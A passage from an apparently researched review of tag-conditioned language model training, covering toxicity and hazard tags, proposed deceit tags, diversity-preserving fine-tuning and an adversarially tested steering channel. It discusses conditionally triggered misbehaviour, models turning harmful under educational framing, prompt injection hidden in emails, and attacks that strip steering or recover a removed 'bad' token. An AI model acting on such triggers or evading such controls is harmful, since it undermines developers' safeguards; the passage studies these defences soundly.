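Lee and colleagues also tested whether a tag can keep a model from using the knowledge it marks unless the tag is present. They took models already trained as assistants and continued pretraining them on biology papers, putting the special token before each sentence that an automatic score rated as hazardous. They then fine-tuned the models to refuse dangerous questions without the token and to give real answers to the same questions with it. The token is absent in normal use.

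On multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, mostly because it refused to answer. Its average on general and biological knowledge fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. A model trained only on the refusals fell to 1.9% on the dangerous questions and 47.9% on general and biological knowledge, because it also refused many harmless questions. Marking the pretraining sentences helped. Lee and colleagues combine safety and retained virology knowledge into one score between 0 and 1, which was 0.83 with the marks and 0.70 when the token was used only in fine-tuning. The targeting of refusals was still far from perfect. When the models wrote out their answers, the marked model refused 88% of the dangerous questions and 30% of the ordinary virology questions.

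In other experiments, unsafe behaviour appeared even without its tag. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a "quarantine" token meant to confine unsafe behaviour, introduced in a stage between pretraining and post-training. When the researchers prompted the model with cues that didn't include the token, every cue increased the bad behaviour. Replacing the token with English synonyms often brought out the behaviour too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

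*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar leak when the condition is written in ordinary words. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The model behaved well in standard tests but gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the prompt had an educational framing. The older GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

One would expect these leaks from the way a network generalises. The training data link bad behaviour to the tag but don't rule out other triggers, so a new prompt that produces activations similar to the tag's can also produce the behaviour. Neither experiment used tags throughout pretraining, and the leaks may be larger or smaller in models trained that way. The leaks do show that good behaviour on a standard set of prompts without the tag is weak evidence that the bad behaviour is contained.

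### What the labels measure

A model learns whatever distinction the annotator draws. Korbak and colleagues used the same toxicity classifier to label the training text and score the output, so the 13-fold reduction covers only the toxicity that classifier detects. If it misses politely worded contempt, the model can learn to write such text after the good token, and the test will not detect it. Their detector for personal data also counted the names of people, places and organisations, so a model can score well partly by avoiding names, which is not the same as protecting private information.

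Small annotator models make errors that a person would notice at once. Maini and colleagues tested several annotators before choosing theirs. One 8-billion-parameter model gave a safety score of 4 to a student's article about motorised sunglasses, because a joke about sunlight suggested "self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A smaller model flagged a rainfall forecast as financial advice. The team rejected both models. To miss as little harmful text as possible, however, they gave each text the higher of two other annotators' scores, which raised the scores of more harmless texts. Training on these texts teaches the model to expect the tag on harmless text, and SafeBeam then steers away from harmless answers.

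Lee and colleagues scored sentences by how closely their wording resembled a list of keywords, and marked those that scored above a cutoff. The marked sentences included a plain statement that certain immune cells control infection with the Epstein–Barr virus. Their cutoff marked 40.5% of the sentences in the biology papers. A stricter cutoff let dangerous answers through more often, and a looser one made the model worse at ordinary virology.

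### Tags for deception and other abstract traits

Roger Dearnaley, a software engineer who writes about AI alignment, has argued for extending judgement tags to traits such as deceit, the pursuit of power, criminality and psychopathy. He reasons that a language model learns to imitate the many kinds of people who wrote its training text, including liars and criminals. A model prompted to play an honest character may still slip into a dishonest one, and a hostile user can push it there. If every deceitful passage in the training text has a deceit tag, a program can block that tag during generation. In Dearnaley's view, the model then never begins to imitate a deceitful character.

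This would replace the problem of making a capable AI honest with that of detecting dishonesty in existing human writing. Dearnaley considers the second problem much easier, because the people who wrote that text were not trying to fool the classifier. He also proposes monitoring the probability of the deceit tag at each token, before blocking the tag, as a warning that the model is inclined to deceive. SafeBeam uses the probability of its harmfulness tag similarly.

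Other tags could be adjustable. A company might block anger in a customer service assistant and allow it in fiction. One reader objected that a model barred from bad text couldn't warn anyone about a danger or explain why something was wrong. Dearnaley answered that the deceit tag should cover deceiving, not writing about deceit, so a truthful report that someone lied would get no tag.

That answer makes the annotator's job harder. An annotator can usually recognize an insult from the words alone, but whether a sentence is deceitful depends on the facts and on what the writer knew, which a single paragraph often doesn't reveal. The annotator will catch lies that the text itself exposes, such as those of a character in a novel, and miss the successful ones. A model trained on such labels might learn to avoid the style of exposed liars. The experiments so far used tags for toxicity, personal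 data, code style and harmful content, and don't show that the method extends to deceit. Dearnaley presented it as a research direction. He thought it might work well up to at least roughly human-level AI, and could still serve as a basis for more capable systems if combined with value learning, in which the AI works out what people want.

In a later reading list, *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment*, Dearnaley traces his interest to Korbak and colleagues' paper and classes the idea as "alignment pretraining". The term now also covers methods without tags. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, adds documents about AI systems behaving well and relies on the model to adopt the behaviour they describe.

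### The bad mode

A model that learns from tagged bad text has to become good at producing such text when given the matching tag. Several readers of Korbak and colleagues' paper and of Dearnaley's proposal worried about this ability. A bug, a leak or a malicious operator could set the tag the wrong way, and the better the tag works, the more reliably the model would misbehave.

Korbak and colleagues tried the bad token, and it tended to produce toxic text. But it gave only imprecise control, because about 95% of sentences carried it. The good token provides 4.3 bits of information about a sentence (log₂ 20), and the bad token only 0.07. A tag reserved for the worst text would give someone trying to misuse the model much better control. The strict definition of "good" therefore makes the good mode safer and the bad mode less dangerous, though nobody has systematically compared what the models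 can do in each.

One proposed remedy is to delete the bad token from the vocabulary before releasing the model, and another is to block the corresponding direction in its activations. Deletion stops users from typing the token, but the behaviour remains in the network. The token enters the network as a list of numbers (768 in a model the size of the one Korbak and colleagues used), so someone with the weights and a few hundred toxic sentences could probably find a working substitute. The leaks from the quarantine token suggest that a suitable prompt might sometimes be enough to trigger the behaviour.

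Dearnaley replied that a dependable bad mode has uses, such as testing other safeguards on a securely isolated model. He agreed that releasing the weights of a model with a working criminality tag would be unwise. He suggested first training a second model to copy the original with that tag permanently off, though he accepted that the copy would write worse crime fiction.

The objection is weaker when a company keeps the weights and runs the model itself. Lee and colleagues put their token at the start of the assistant's turn, where only the company's software can write. When they tested dangerous questions with the token typed into them, as a user might do, the model refused 88.8%, compared with 86.3% without the token, so typing it gained the user nothing. When the software split the typed token into ordinary characters, the refusal rate was 97.3%. They exclude attackers who have the weights,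 and say that an open release would need further defences.

How serious the objection is also depends on the trait. An ordinary model will write toxic text after a toxic prompt, so a toxicity tag mainly makes such text easier to get. The objection would be more serious for a tag that reliably produced competent deception, because ordinary prompts may produce it much less reliably.

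## Where the tag comes from when the model generates text

In training, the annotator reads each chunk before tagging it. When a model generates text, the chunk doesn't exist yet, so the tag needs another source. The user can choose it, as CTRL's users did. The developer can use the same tag for every request, as Korbak and colleagues did with their good token. Or the model can generate its own tags from the context and then write text to match, as Springer and colleagues' models do.

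### What steering means in each case

If a person sets the tag, steering means generating the kind of text that person asked for, and the natural measure is how often the text fits the tag.

If the developer fixes the tag, steering is a policy that applies to every user, and the measure of success is how rarely unwanted text gets through. Even then, the model may partly control the tags. According to Korbak's later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), the program that generated Python code blocked only the bad token, so the model could still write the good token before each new line or leave it out.

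If the model samples its own tag, nobody has made a request that the text could fail to meet. Its output follows the mixture

p(text | context) = Σ over tags c of p(c | context) × p(text | context, c),

which has the same form as the prediction of a model without tags. A perfectly trained model would write the same range of text either way. Self-chosen tags are useful because they divide generation into two steps, and a person or a training procedure can then change one step without the other.

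*Live Music Models* (2025) describes a music generator that first predicts control tokens for properties such as tempo and brightness, then predicts the next two seconds of sound. The user can override some or all of the control tokens. For simple controls, the user can also make certain values more likely by setting preferences, which the program adds to the model's scores for those values. The same arithmetic would work for text. If a model gives the tag "baking" a 1 in 500 chance after a paragraph about ferries, a preference that multiplies its odds by 100 raises the chance to about 17%. Castillo and colleagues similarly blend a person's target with the features their model predicts for the next chunk.

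Springer and colleagues intervene in training instead. They want fine-tuning to change how the model writes a reply without changing the range of things it writes about.

### Separating the subject from the wording

They first compared published base models (the text predictors that pretraining produces) from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with the official assistants built from them, having each write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger assistants mostly wrote less varied stories than smaller assistants. Assistants still wrote less varied stories than base models when asked to brainstorm first or to write up to 32 different stories in one session.

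Springer and colleagues explain the loss with a factorisation. Let x be the prompt, y the reply and z its meaning, which covers such choices as topic, setting and characters. Pretraining gives the model a distribution R(z | x) over meanings and a distribution Q(y | x, z) over wordings. The fine-tuning data have their own versions, R* and Q*:

P*(y | x) = ∫ R*(z | x) Q*(y | x, z) dz.

Ordinary SFT trains the model to match P*, so it replaces both R and Q. The developer wants Q*, which contains the helpful manner and the tidy prose. But R* comes along with it, and R* is narrow if the example replies cover few subjects. The distribution that Springer and colleagues aim for keeps the old R:

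P*_R(y | x) = ∫ R(z | x) Q*(y | x, z) dz.

Suppose stories have only two settings, a village and a spaceship. The base model picks each half the time and writes both badly. The fine-tuning stories are well written, but 95% of them are set in villages. After ordinary SFT, the model writes good stories, 95% of them set in villages. Under P*_R, it would write good stories split evenly between the two settings.

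Independent work supports part of this diagnosis. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of the open model Olmo 3 through post-training. Variety dropped steeply during SFT when the example answers came from only two teacher models. With broader data, the sharpest drop came later, during direct preference optimisation. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes the loss to preference data, because people comparing answers tend to favour familiar text. Springer and colleagues' models go through SFT only, so their experiments don't show whether the variety would survive preference training.

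### Masking the tags during fine-tuning

The method, called annotation-anchored training, applies this factorisation with tags as z. The model first pretrains on tagged paragraphs. For fine-tuning, the annotator tags every example reply, and the model trains on the prompt, the tags and the reply, in that order. The loss counts only the reply, so the model learns to write a good reply given its tags, which is Q*, but gets no direct training on which tags to choose. At generation, the model writes some tags and then the reply, and the evaluation discards the tags.

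The mask protects R less than the formula implies, because the same weights produce both tags and replies, so training on replies also shifts the probabilities of tags. Springer and colleagues say only that the gradients "primarily" change Q.

Masking every tag also means that fine-tuning never teaches the model to begin its turn in a conversation by writing tags. The model learned to write them between the paragraphs of a document, so after a user's request it might produce a malformed tag or none at all. In 0.3% of the examples, or about 2,800 conversations, Springer and colleagues therefore leave the keys in the loss and mask only the values. For a tag such as location:Baghdad, the model trains on "location:" but not on "Baghdad". This keeps the format stable without teaching the model the narrow set of places in the fine-tuning data. A model that writes "location:" more often will probably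 also write more stories with a definite place, but so few examples should have little effect.

A harder problem is that developers want to change some choices of meaning, such as whether to refuse a dangerous request. The fine-tuning mixture includes more than 100,000 safety examples, and a refusal in it might carry a tag such as action:refusal. Because the loss excludes that value, the model isn't directly trained to choose it for dangerous requests. It may instead pick a tag typical of web text on the subject and write a reply to match. The model could still learn to refuse when it generates the wording, but Springer and colleagues' evaluations cover variety, quality, knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, not refusals. A developer could keep the full tag in the loss for safety examples and mask the value elsewhere.

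### Measuring variety by meaning

Counting different strings is a poor measure of variety because many strings can mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. Ordinary entropy is −Σ p log p over all possible answers. Semantic entropy first adds up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing, then applies the formula to the totals.

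In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94, using natural logarithms. The first two answers mean the same thing and have a total probability of 0.9, so the entropy over the two distinct meanings is only 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues wanted to detect when a model is unsure of a fact, so a low value was a good sign for them, but a high value is better for someone who wants many different stories.

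Springer and colleagues adapt the measure for their Stories benchmark. The Qwen model that wrote the training tags labels each story with one word for each of eight attributes: summary, main character's name, location, genre, narrative structure, cultural context, worldbuilding and imagery. For each attribute, they compute the entropy of the labels across all the stories, then average the eight values. Measured in bits, as their other entropies are, a score of 8.56 is equivalent to about 380 equally common labels, and 6.88 to about 120.

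In this version, the judge must give one word that is "very specific to the story", and synonyms aren't merged, so "forest" and "woods" count as two locations. A limited sample of stories also misses rare labels. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses a similar estimate and notes that it tends to be too low, but argues that comparisons are still fair when every method produces the same number of samples. The shortfall is usually larger for the more varied model, so differences between models may be somewhat larger than the estimates show.

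### How much variety survived fine-tuning

Springer and colleagues ran the full pipeline at three sizes and sampled stories at ordinary randomness.

| Model | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, standard pretraining | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Base model, tagged pretraining | 8.51 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
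| The same, with no tags at generation | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

At 2.5 billion parameters, ordinary SFT lowered the score from 8.56 to 6.88, a loss of 1.68. The tagged model finished at 8.30, a loss of 0.26. That is roughly a sixth of the loss from ordinary SFT, hence the paper's headline claim that diversity collapse was six times smaller.

The headline percentage is from the model size with the best result. The same calculation gives about 73% at 0.6 billion parameters (1.01 of 1.38) and 56% at 1 billion (1.03 of 1.83). The percentage falls and then rises across the three sizes, so these results can't establish that the method improves with size.

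These shares also compare the tagged models with a base model they didn't start from. The 2.5-billion-parameter model pretrained on tags scored 8.27 before fine-tuning and 8.30 after it, so it lost nothing on this measure. The two smaller tagged models lost 0.64 and 0.60, less than half of what the standard models of the same size lost in ordinary SFT. Some of that loss may come from tags and replies sharing weights.

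The last row of the table gives the scores when the fine-tuned models skipped the tags and wrote the reply directly. The two smaller models scored below ordinary SFT, and the largest scored only 0.13 above it. Fine-tuning had evidently made the reply-writing step as a whole narrower, like the fine-tuning data, and the models avoided this only by generating tags first. Part of the drop may also come from the unfamiliar format, because every reply in fine-tuning had tags in front. Annotation-anchored fine-tuning of a model pretrained without tags gave a small gain over ordinary SFT at 1 billion parameters.

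Springer and colleagues also varied how much fine-tuning the models received. Under ordinary SFT, a model's stories became less varied as it trained on more examples and as it fitted held-out fine-tuning data better. With annotation-anchored training, the stories became more varied on both measures. This supports the factorisation, because fitting the example replies more closely should narrow the subjects only if the model is learning the subjects from those replies.

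### Conversation, quality and temperature

The other three benchmarks, NoveltyBench, WildChat and InfinityChat, use conversational prompts. Springer and colleagues turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. They measured the variety of a set of responses as one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs, so identical responses would score zero. The tagged models produced more varied responses than the standard ones on all three benchmarks and at all three model sizes. On NoveltyBench and WildChat, the tagged models' responses also became more varied as model size increased.

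Embeddings can miss similarities that a reader would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined the openings and emotional arcs of stories and found that models converged on similar patterns in both, even after training designed to preserve diversity. A measure based on embeddings could rate stories about different people in different places as varied even if they all begin and end the same way.

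A model can also score well on variety by writing nonsense, so the judge rated responses from 1 to 5 for coherence, relevance to the prompt and narrative interest. Springer and colleagues compared variety and quality at different temperatures. To sample at temperature T, a program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.6, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes about 3.2 times as likely, so the text becomes more predictable and repetitive.

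For ordinary SFT models, raising the temperature lowered the quality of the stories and, past a certain point, stopped adding variety. The tagged models wrote much more varied stories of similar quality, and the results on the conversational benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The temperature applies to both the tags and the reply. One could instead sample the tags at a high temperature and the reply at a lower one, which might give unusual subjects and careful prose.

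The same Qwen model wrote the training tags, labelled the stories and graded their quality, so it might favour text organised around its own categories. As a check, Springer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 label stories from the two fine-tuned models with 2.5 billion parameters.

| Temperature | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 5.07 | 6.88 | 7.39 | 6.94 | 6.41 |
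| Annotation-anchored training | 7.13 | 8.36 | 8.10 | 7.39 | 6.80 |

The tagged model scored higher than the standard model at every temperature. But at temperature 1, the setting used for the headline result, its lead was 0.71, half the 1.42 measured with Qwen's labels. The lead was largest at low temperatures, where text is usually most coherent, and at 0.9 the tagged model scored higher than the standard model did at any temperature. Both models' scores fell at the highest temperatures, although more randomness should increase variety, possibly because GPT-5.4 gave many incoherent stories the same few labels.

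Not all variety is worth keeping. In the Olmo 3 study, the variety of answers narrowed on some tasks almost entirely because wrong answers were removed, while on others most of the loss was among correct answers. A base model's variety score is therefore a doubtful target for questions that have a right answer.

### Fine-tuning on five topics or forty-eight

If annotation-anchored training separates subject from wording, the variety of the output shouldn't depend on the variety of the fine-tuning data. Springer and colleagues tested this with SimpleStories, a collection of 2 million short stories. GPT-4o-mini wrote the stories on specified topics, such as talking animals and haunted places, and in specified personas, such as a pedant, a jester and a hopeless romantic.

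They built six fine-tuning sets of about 200,000 stories each. Three sets covered 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal shares, which gives entropies of 2.3, 3.8 and 5.6 bits. The other three covered 8, 12 or 23 personas, with entropies of 3.0, 3.6 and 4.5 bits. They fine-tuned a standard and a tagged model with 2.5 billion parameters on each set, then had the Qwen judge label the topic or persona of the models' stories.

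With ordinary SFT, narrower data led to narrower output. The variety of the tagged models' output depended much less on the range of topics in the data, and hardly at all on the range of personas. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the Stories benchmark, because the researchers changed the variety of the data directly while holding the number of examples roughly constant. The same behavior is a drawback when narrow output is the goal. A publisher that fine-tunes a tagged model on five topics because it wants stories about only those five would get plenty about other topics, and would have to block or set the tags to prevent it.

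### Whether the replies fit their tags

High variety shows that replies depend on their tags, but not that they match them. Gao and colleagues found that random strings worked as well as real web domains. A tag could similarly make stories more varied by changing them in arbitrary ways, so that "Baghdad" produces an unusual story that has nothing to do with Baghdad.

Springer and colleagues print a few samples. In one, the model generated the tags location:Baghdad and entity:Mir Hussein. The story introduces a young woman named Amira and then a pair called Mir Hussein and Abbey, but the printed passage is set in "a quiet corner of the world" and doesn't mention Baghdad. Another sample, tagged with world-building and global issues, describes rising crime and a decline in medicine, which fits the tags reasonably well, though the prose is awkward. The two samples from ordinary SFT are more fluent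 and more conventional. One is about a girl named Alice in a tiny cottage, and the other mentions a father who works as a gardener.

The awkwardness points to a gap in the factorisation. The model learns Q* only from tags in the fine-tuning data, but it draws its tags from the much wider range in the pretraining data. For a rare tag, it has few or no good replies to learn from, so it has to generalise from other subjects.

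Neither the main experiments nor the appendices measure how often a reply fits its tags, whether the model or a user chose them. The researchers could test this by running the existing annotator on finished replies and comparing its tags with those the model sampled, then repeating the comparison with tags a user set. Replies could fit the user's tags much less often, because every set of tags in fine-tuning came from a real reply to the same prompt. Fine-tuning therefore included no examples of tags that conflict with the request.

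## When the tag and the surrounding text disagree

A tag adds little when the surrounding text already suggests the same kind of continuation. Steering is harder when the tag and the text conflict. CTRL's codes mostly failed in such cases, including its star ratings on book passages and its Wikipedia code after toxic openings.

Part of the difficulty comes from how attention works. At each position, an attention layer takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, with weights that add up to one. A few tag tokens share those weights with the rest of the context, which in ordinary documents is usually a better guide to the next token. Anyone who can add text can also add more evidence against the tag, or something that looks like a tag.

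*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem. An assistant that summarises emails should follow its developer's instructions and ignore any instructions inside the emails. The usual approach puts special tokens around each part and explains in the prompt which part is which. *ASIDE* instead rotates the list of numbers that represents each email token at the network's input. This marks every email token, and no text in an email can remove the mark, because the software decides which tokens to rotate.

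They tested six open models by placing a stray instruction in either the developer's text or the data. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the developer's text and ignored it in the data. Rotation scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than special tokens. On one test of malicious instructions hidden in text, the attacks' average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. But taking the mark out of the text isn't enough by itself, because an earlier design that adds a learned vector to the data tokens instead of rotating them brought no consistent gain.

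Castillo and colleagues keep tags out of the text and train their two models, Mancelle-3B and Mancelle-400M, to depend on the tags from the start of pretraining.

### Building tags from another model's features

The tags come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a language model's activations into more readable parts. A single number in the activations usually helps represent many things. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each token's activations as a sum of a few of them. Many features respond to a recognisable subject or style.

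*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025) had already used such features in pretraining. Its model predicts the features from the text so far and mixes them into its activations to predict text better. Castillo and colleagues instead compute the features from the upcoming chunk and use them as tags.

The researchers started with 65,536 features from a published autoencoder for Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reviewed each feature's description and examples and rejected the inconsistent ones. This review and limits on how often a feature could occur left 16,261 features. The researchers checked 150 of the decisions by hand and agreed with about 80%. They then merged features with similar descriptions and chose the groups that best covered the corpus, with at most 100 active in any one chunk. This produced 844 units, with a median of five features each.

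A unit counts as present if any of its features responds to any token in the chunk, so a passing phrase can be enough to make it count. To limit the number of tags, the program draws a random number for each chunk, averaging about 12, and keeps that many units, choosing those that respond most strongly compared with their usual level. It also marks about 11 units as absent and leaves the rest unspecified. Varying the counts prevents the model from depending on a fixed number of tags.

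Twelve units chosen from 844 carry at most about 88 bits, compared with 5.6 for one of CTRL's fifty codes. The real figure is lower because related units tend to occur together. Still, the model can improve its predictions much more by using such a list than by using one good-or-bad label.

A broad vocabulary also reduces the need to retrain for each new topic, which CTRL's fixed list required. With 844 units, a developer can try to describe a new target by combining existing ones.

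### The control channel

Mancelle has an encoder that reads the tags and a decoder of equal depth and width that reads and writes the text. Every decoder layer includes cross-attention, which lets each text position draw on the encoder's output. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so the text can't change how the encoder represents the tags. Each position can attend only to the tags of its own chunk, so tags from earlier chunks don't carry over.

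Cross-attention weights add up to one over the tags alone, so a long context doesn't dilute them as it can dilute a tag in the text stream. The architecture also protects the tags from being rewritten. But the decoder combines information from the tags with information from the text and can learn to give the tags little influence, so training has to make it use them.

The text can also influence which tags the encoder receives, because the decoder chooses them when nobody supplies any. A second training objective, with a tenth of the weight of next-token prediction, teaches the decoder to predict from each chunk which units will be present in the next one. During generation, the program turns the highest-scoring units into "present" tags and the lowest-scoring into "absent" tags.

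A person steers by blending a target into these predictions. The target can come from 144 example texts, half of which show the desired concept. The program takes the average unit activity in the texts that show the concept and subtracts the average in the rest. The target can also come from a one-sentence description. The program compares it with the units' descriptions and adjusts the result with a small trained network. At strength 0 the model uses only its own tags, and at strength 6 the target replaces them.

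### Training on documents that change course

Castillo and colleagues also changed the text so that the context was less useful for predicting what came next. They cut the documents at 15% of the chunk boundaries and shuffled the continuations among the cuts. A story about a cancelled ferry might then continue as a guide to mortgages. The tags still describe the mortgage chunk correctly, so the model can lower its loss by relying on them instead of the ferry story.

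The Paris example from earlier shows why this should help. Suppose that mortgages come up in 1% of all chunks but in 1 in 10,000 chunks that follow a ferry story, and that a mortgage tag multiplies the odds by 800. A model trained perfectly on ordinary documents would write about mortgages only 7% of the time when given the tag after a ferry story. Splicing makes a random chunk follow the story 15% of the time. This raises the chance of mortgages to about 0.16% before the model reads the tag and 56% after. The increase comes from making abrupt changes of subject more common, since the annotator is no more accurate than before.

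At a splice, the program also chooses the "absent" tags differently, picking units that are strong in the original continuation but weak in the text that replaced it. After the ferry story, these might include travel and the sea. This trains the model to ignore the most natural continuation.

Fine-tuning used a similar method. In about 361,000 conversations, GPT-4.1-mini answered an ordinary request in a way shaped by a random concept, without naming the concept. The tags came from the finished reply. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna did worse in a pilot because changing the concept changed the tags less. Its replies to the same request under different concepts shared 28% of their strongest features, compared with 18.5% for GPT-4.1-mini. The team discarded 12% of the concept-shaped replies because the concept had changed a factual answer.

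### Steering toward an unrelated concept

Castillo and colleagues tested steering with AxBench, a public benchmark that pairs concepts with unrelated requests. A model might have to explain the price of Kobe beef while bringing in loans and mortgages, so the tag and the request already disagree slightly. The test covered 100 concepts with ten requests each. GPT-5.6 Luna rated each reply from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency.

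The closest baseline was Pythia-2.8B, an open model pretrained on 300 billion tokens, which the team fine-tuned as an assistant. Mancelle-3B trained on about 500 billion tokens, counting repeats. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B are similar in size but trained on more than 10 trillion. The team steered the baselines with prompts, activation vectors and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They trained a new set for each concept.

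They also fine-tuned Pythia further on the steered conversations, with the concept in the prompt. One version received the concept as an instruction, and the other as a list of up to four of Mancelle's units, each with a level from 0 to 10. The table gives each method's scores at the strength that produced the most of the concept.

| Model and method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
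| Mancelle-3B, target from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B, target from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia, prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, LoRA | 0.89 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| Pythia, activation vector | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia fine-tuned on steered data, instruction | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia fine-tuned on steered data, list of units | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5, prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
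| SmolLM3, prompt | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

Unsteered replies from Mancelle-3B scored 0.27 for the concept, so the channel works. On Pythia, it steered much more strongly than prompts or LoRA, and the activation vector came close only by ruining the text. On the two better-trained models, the channel steered about as strongly as prompts, with differences within the noise.

The fine-tuned Pythia that received an instruction steered more strongly than Mancelle-3B and was more fluent. Castillo and colleagues point out that the comparison favours Pythia, because its instructions had the same form in training and testing, whereas Mancelle's training tags came from the reply itself, which does not exist yet at test time. That is a reasonable explanation for Mancelle's weaker result, but any user would face the same mismatch. The Pythia version that received the list of units matched Mancelle steered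 by a description. Without an adversary, then, a model can learn to follow a concept in its prompt at least as well as Mancelle follows its channel.

The judge's ratings are too rough to support fine distinctions. Three people rated 150 replies and gave the same score as the judge for the concept 60% of the time. They agreed with one another 54% of the time.

Raising the strength setting increases the concept score unevenly. Mancelle-3B scored 0.37 at strength 3, 0.57 at 4, 1.00 at 5 and 1.31 at 6. The unevenness may arise because the encoder receives only the top- and bottom-ranked units, so a target does little until its units outrank the ones the model predicted.

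The printed samples also differ in how well they follow the target concept. Mancelle-3B, steered toward the mortgage concept at full strength, answered a question about Kobe beef by describing the beef's "high liquidity premiums in international real estate marketplaces". But when it was steered toward rental services and asked about drawers for clothes, it described dressers and console tables and never mentioned renting.

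### What the channel costs

Mancelle-3B scored a little below the fine-tuned Pythia on most standard benchmarks. It scored 35.0% to Pythia's 38.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge; 55.0% to 59.6% on easier school science; and 14.0% to 15.2% on coding. Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 scored far higher on all three, as expected from their training.

Castillo and colleagues blame the small deficit against Pythia on repeating the training text, but results from their smaller models make this doubtful. They compared Mancelle-400M with two ordinary decoders as controls, trained on the same documents for the same number of steps. One control had 399 million parameters, matching Mancelle-400M's total size, and the other had 286 million, matching its decoder. The controls scored 30.0% and 29.0% on MMLU, while Mancelle-400M scored 20.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On the easier science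 test, the controls scored 35.8% and 37.4%, and Mancelle-400M scored 23.4%.

All three models repeated the data, so repetition alone can't explain the gap. Decoder size can't either, because the smaller control had the same decoder. Another run suggests that splicing made little difference to benchmark scores. A plausible cause is the quality of the tags the model predicts for itself. An older version of Mancelle-3B scored 92.2% on MMLU when given tags computed from the correct answers. Those tags gave the answers away, so the score doesn't measure knowledge, but it shows how strongly the decoder can rely on its tags. A model that relies on them that much may score worse when it predicts them badly.

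Labelling is the other step that needs a lot of resources. If no text had been repeated, labelling would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining. Even with repeated text, the dataset takes up 2.7 terabytes when compressed.

### Steering under attack

The main claim for the control channel is that it keeps steering the model even when someone tries to counteract it. Castillo and colleagues tested this with adversaries who could add text to the user's request but couldn't change the tags. The adversaries tried to remove the tagged concept from the reply while keeping the reply fluent. Each test used 50 concepts, with ten requests per concept.

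Two adversaries saw only the model's replies. One was a language model that revised its added text over up to eight attempts, and the other was a small model trained separately against each target. Two stronger adversaries could calculate how changes to the input would affect the model's output. They replaced words with vectors that were either unrestricted or limited to blends of real tokens. The table gives the share of the concept score that remained under attack.

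| Adversary | Mancelle-3B, examples | Mancelle-3B, description | Pythia fine-tuned, instruction | Pythia fine-tuned, list | Qwen2.5, prompt | SmolLM3, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised text, replies only | 92% | 88% | 85% | 73% | 26% | 19% |
| Trained attacker, replies only | 96% | 98% | 69% | 82% | 22% | 29% |
| Full calculation, unrestricted inputs | 81% | 81% | 33% | 36% | 45% | 34% |
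| Full calculation, blends of real tokens | 91% | 92% | 33% | 42% | 51% | 50% |

These percentages don't show how complete some of the failures were. Qwen2.5 scored 0.29 for the concept without steering. After the first attack, its prompt-steered replies scored 0.32, so the added text had removed nearly all of the steering's effect. Fluency improved from 1.56 to 1.71.

Percentages can also make a method that barely steers look better than it is, because it has little steering to lose. For the trained attacker, the team therefore counted the concepts that each method had clearly expressed before the attack, and how many of those the attacker removed while keeping the text fluent. The attacker removed 2 of 37 concepts from Mancelle-3B steered by examples, 1 of 33 from Mancelle-3B steered by a description, 21 of 47 from the fine-tuned Pythia that received an instruction, and 37 of 39 from Qwen2.5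 steered by a prompt.

After the first adversary, the fine-tuned Pythia had lost a larger share of its concept score than Mancelle-3B, but its score was still higher, at 1.41 compared with 1.23. Mancelle-3B scored higher against the trained attacker, with 1.33 to Pythia's 1.14, and against unrestricted numerical inputs, with 1.06 to Pythia's 0.56.

Some of a model's resistance to added text comes from not following instructions. A request to avoid financial language works best on models that follow requests well, and Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 do that better than Mancelle-3B. Castillo and colleagues offer this explanation for a comparison at 400 million parameters, where all the models resisted the first adversary about equally. The numerical attacks are better evidence for the channel because they don't depend on the model understanding a request. Under those attacks, Mancelle-3B's lead over the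 fine-tuned Pythia grew.

The tests covered only part of the problem that motivated the design. Replies were 128 tokens long and followed a single request, so the tests didn't measure whether a long conversation would pull the model away from its tags. The concepts were ordinary subjects, so the tests also didn't measure whether a tag could keep a model from helping with something dangerous.

The attacks also used Mancelle at strength 6, where the target replaces the model's own predictions. They therefore provide little evidence about an adversary who writes text to change the tags the model itself predicts. Castillo and colleagues list such attacks as a weakness of the channel, though they expect them to require access to the network's internals.

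### When the attacker can reach the internals

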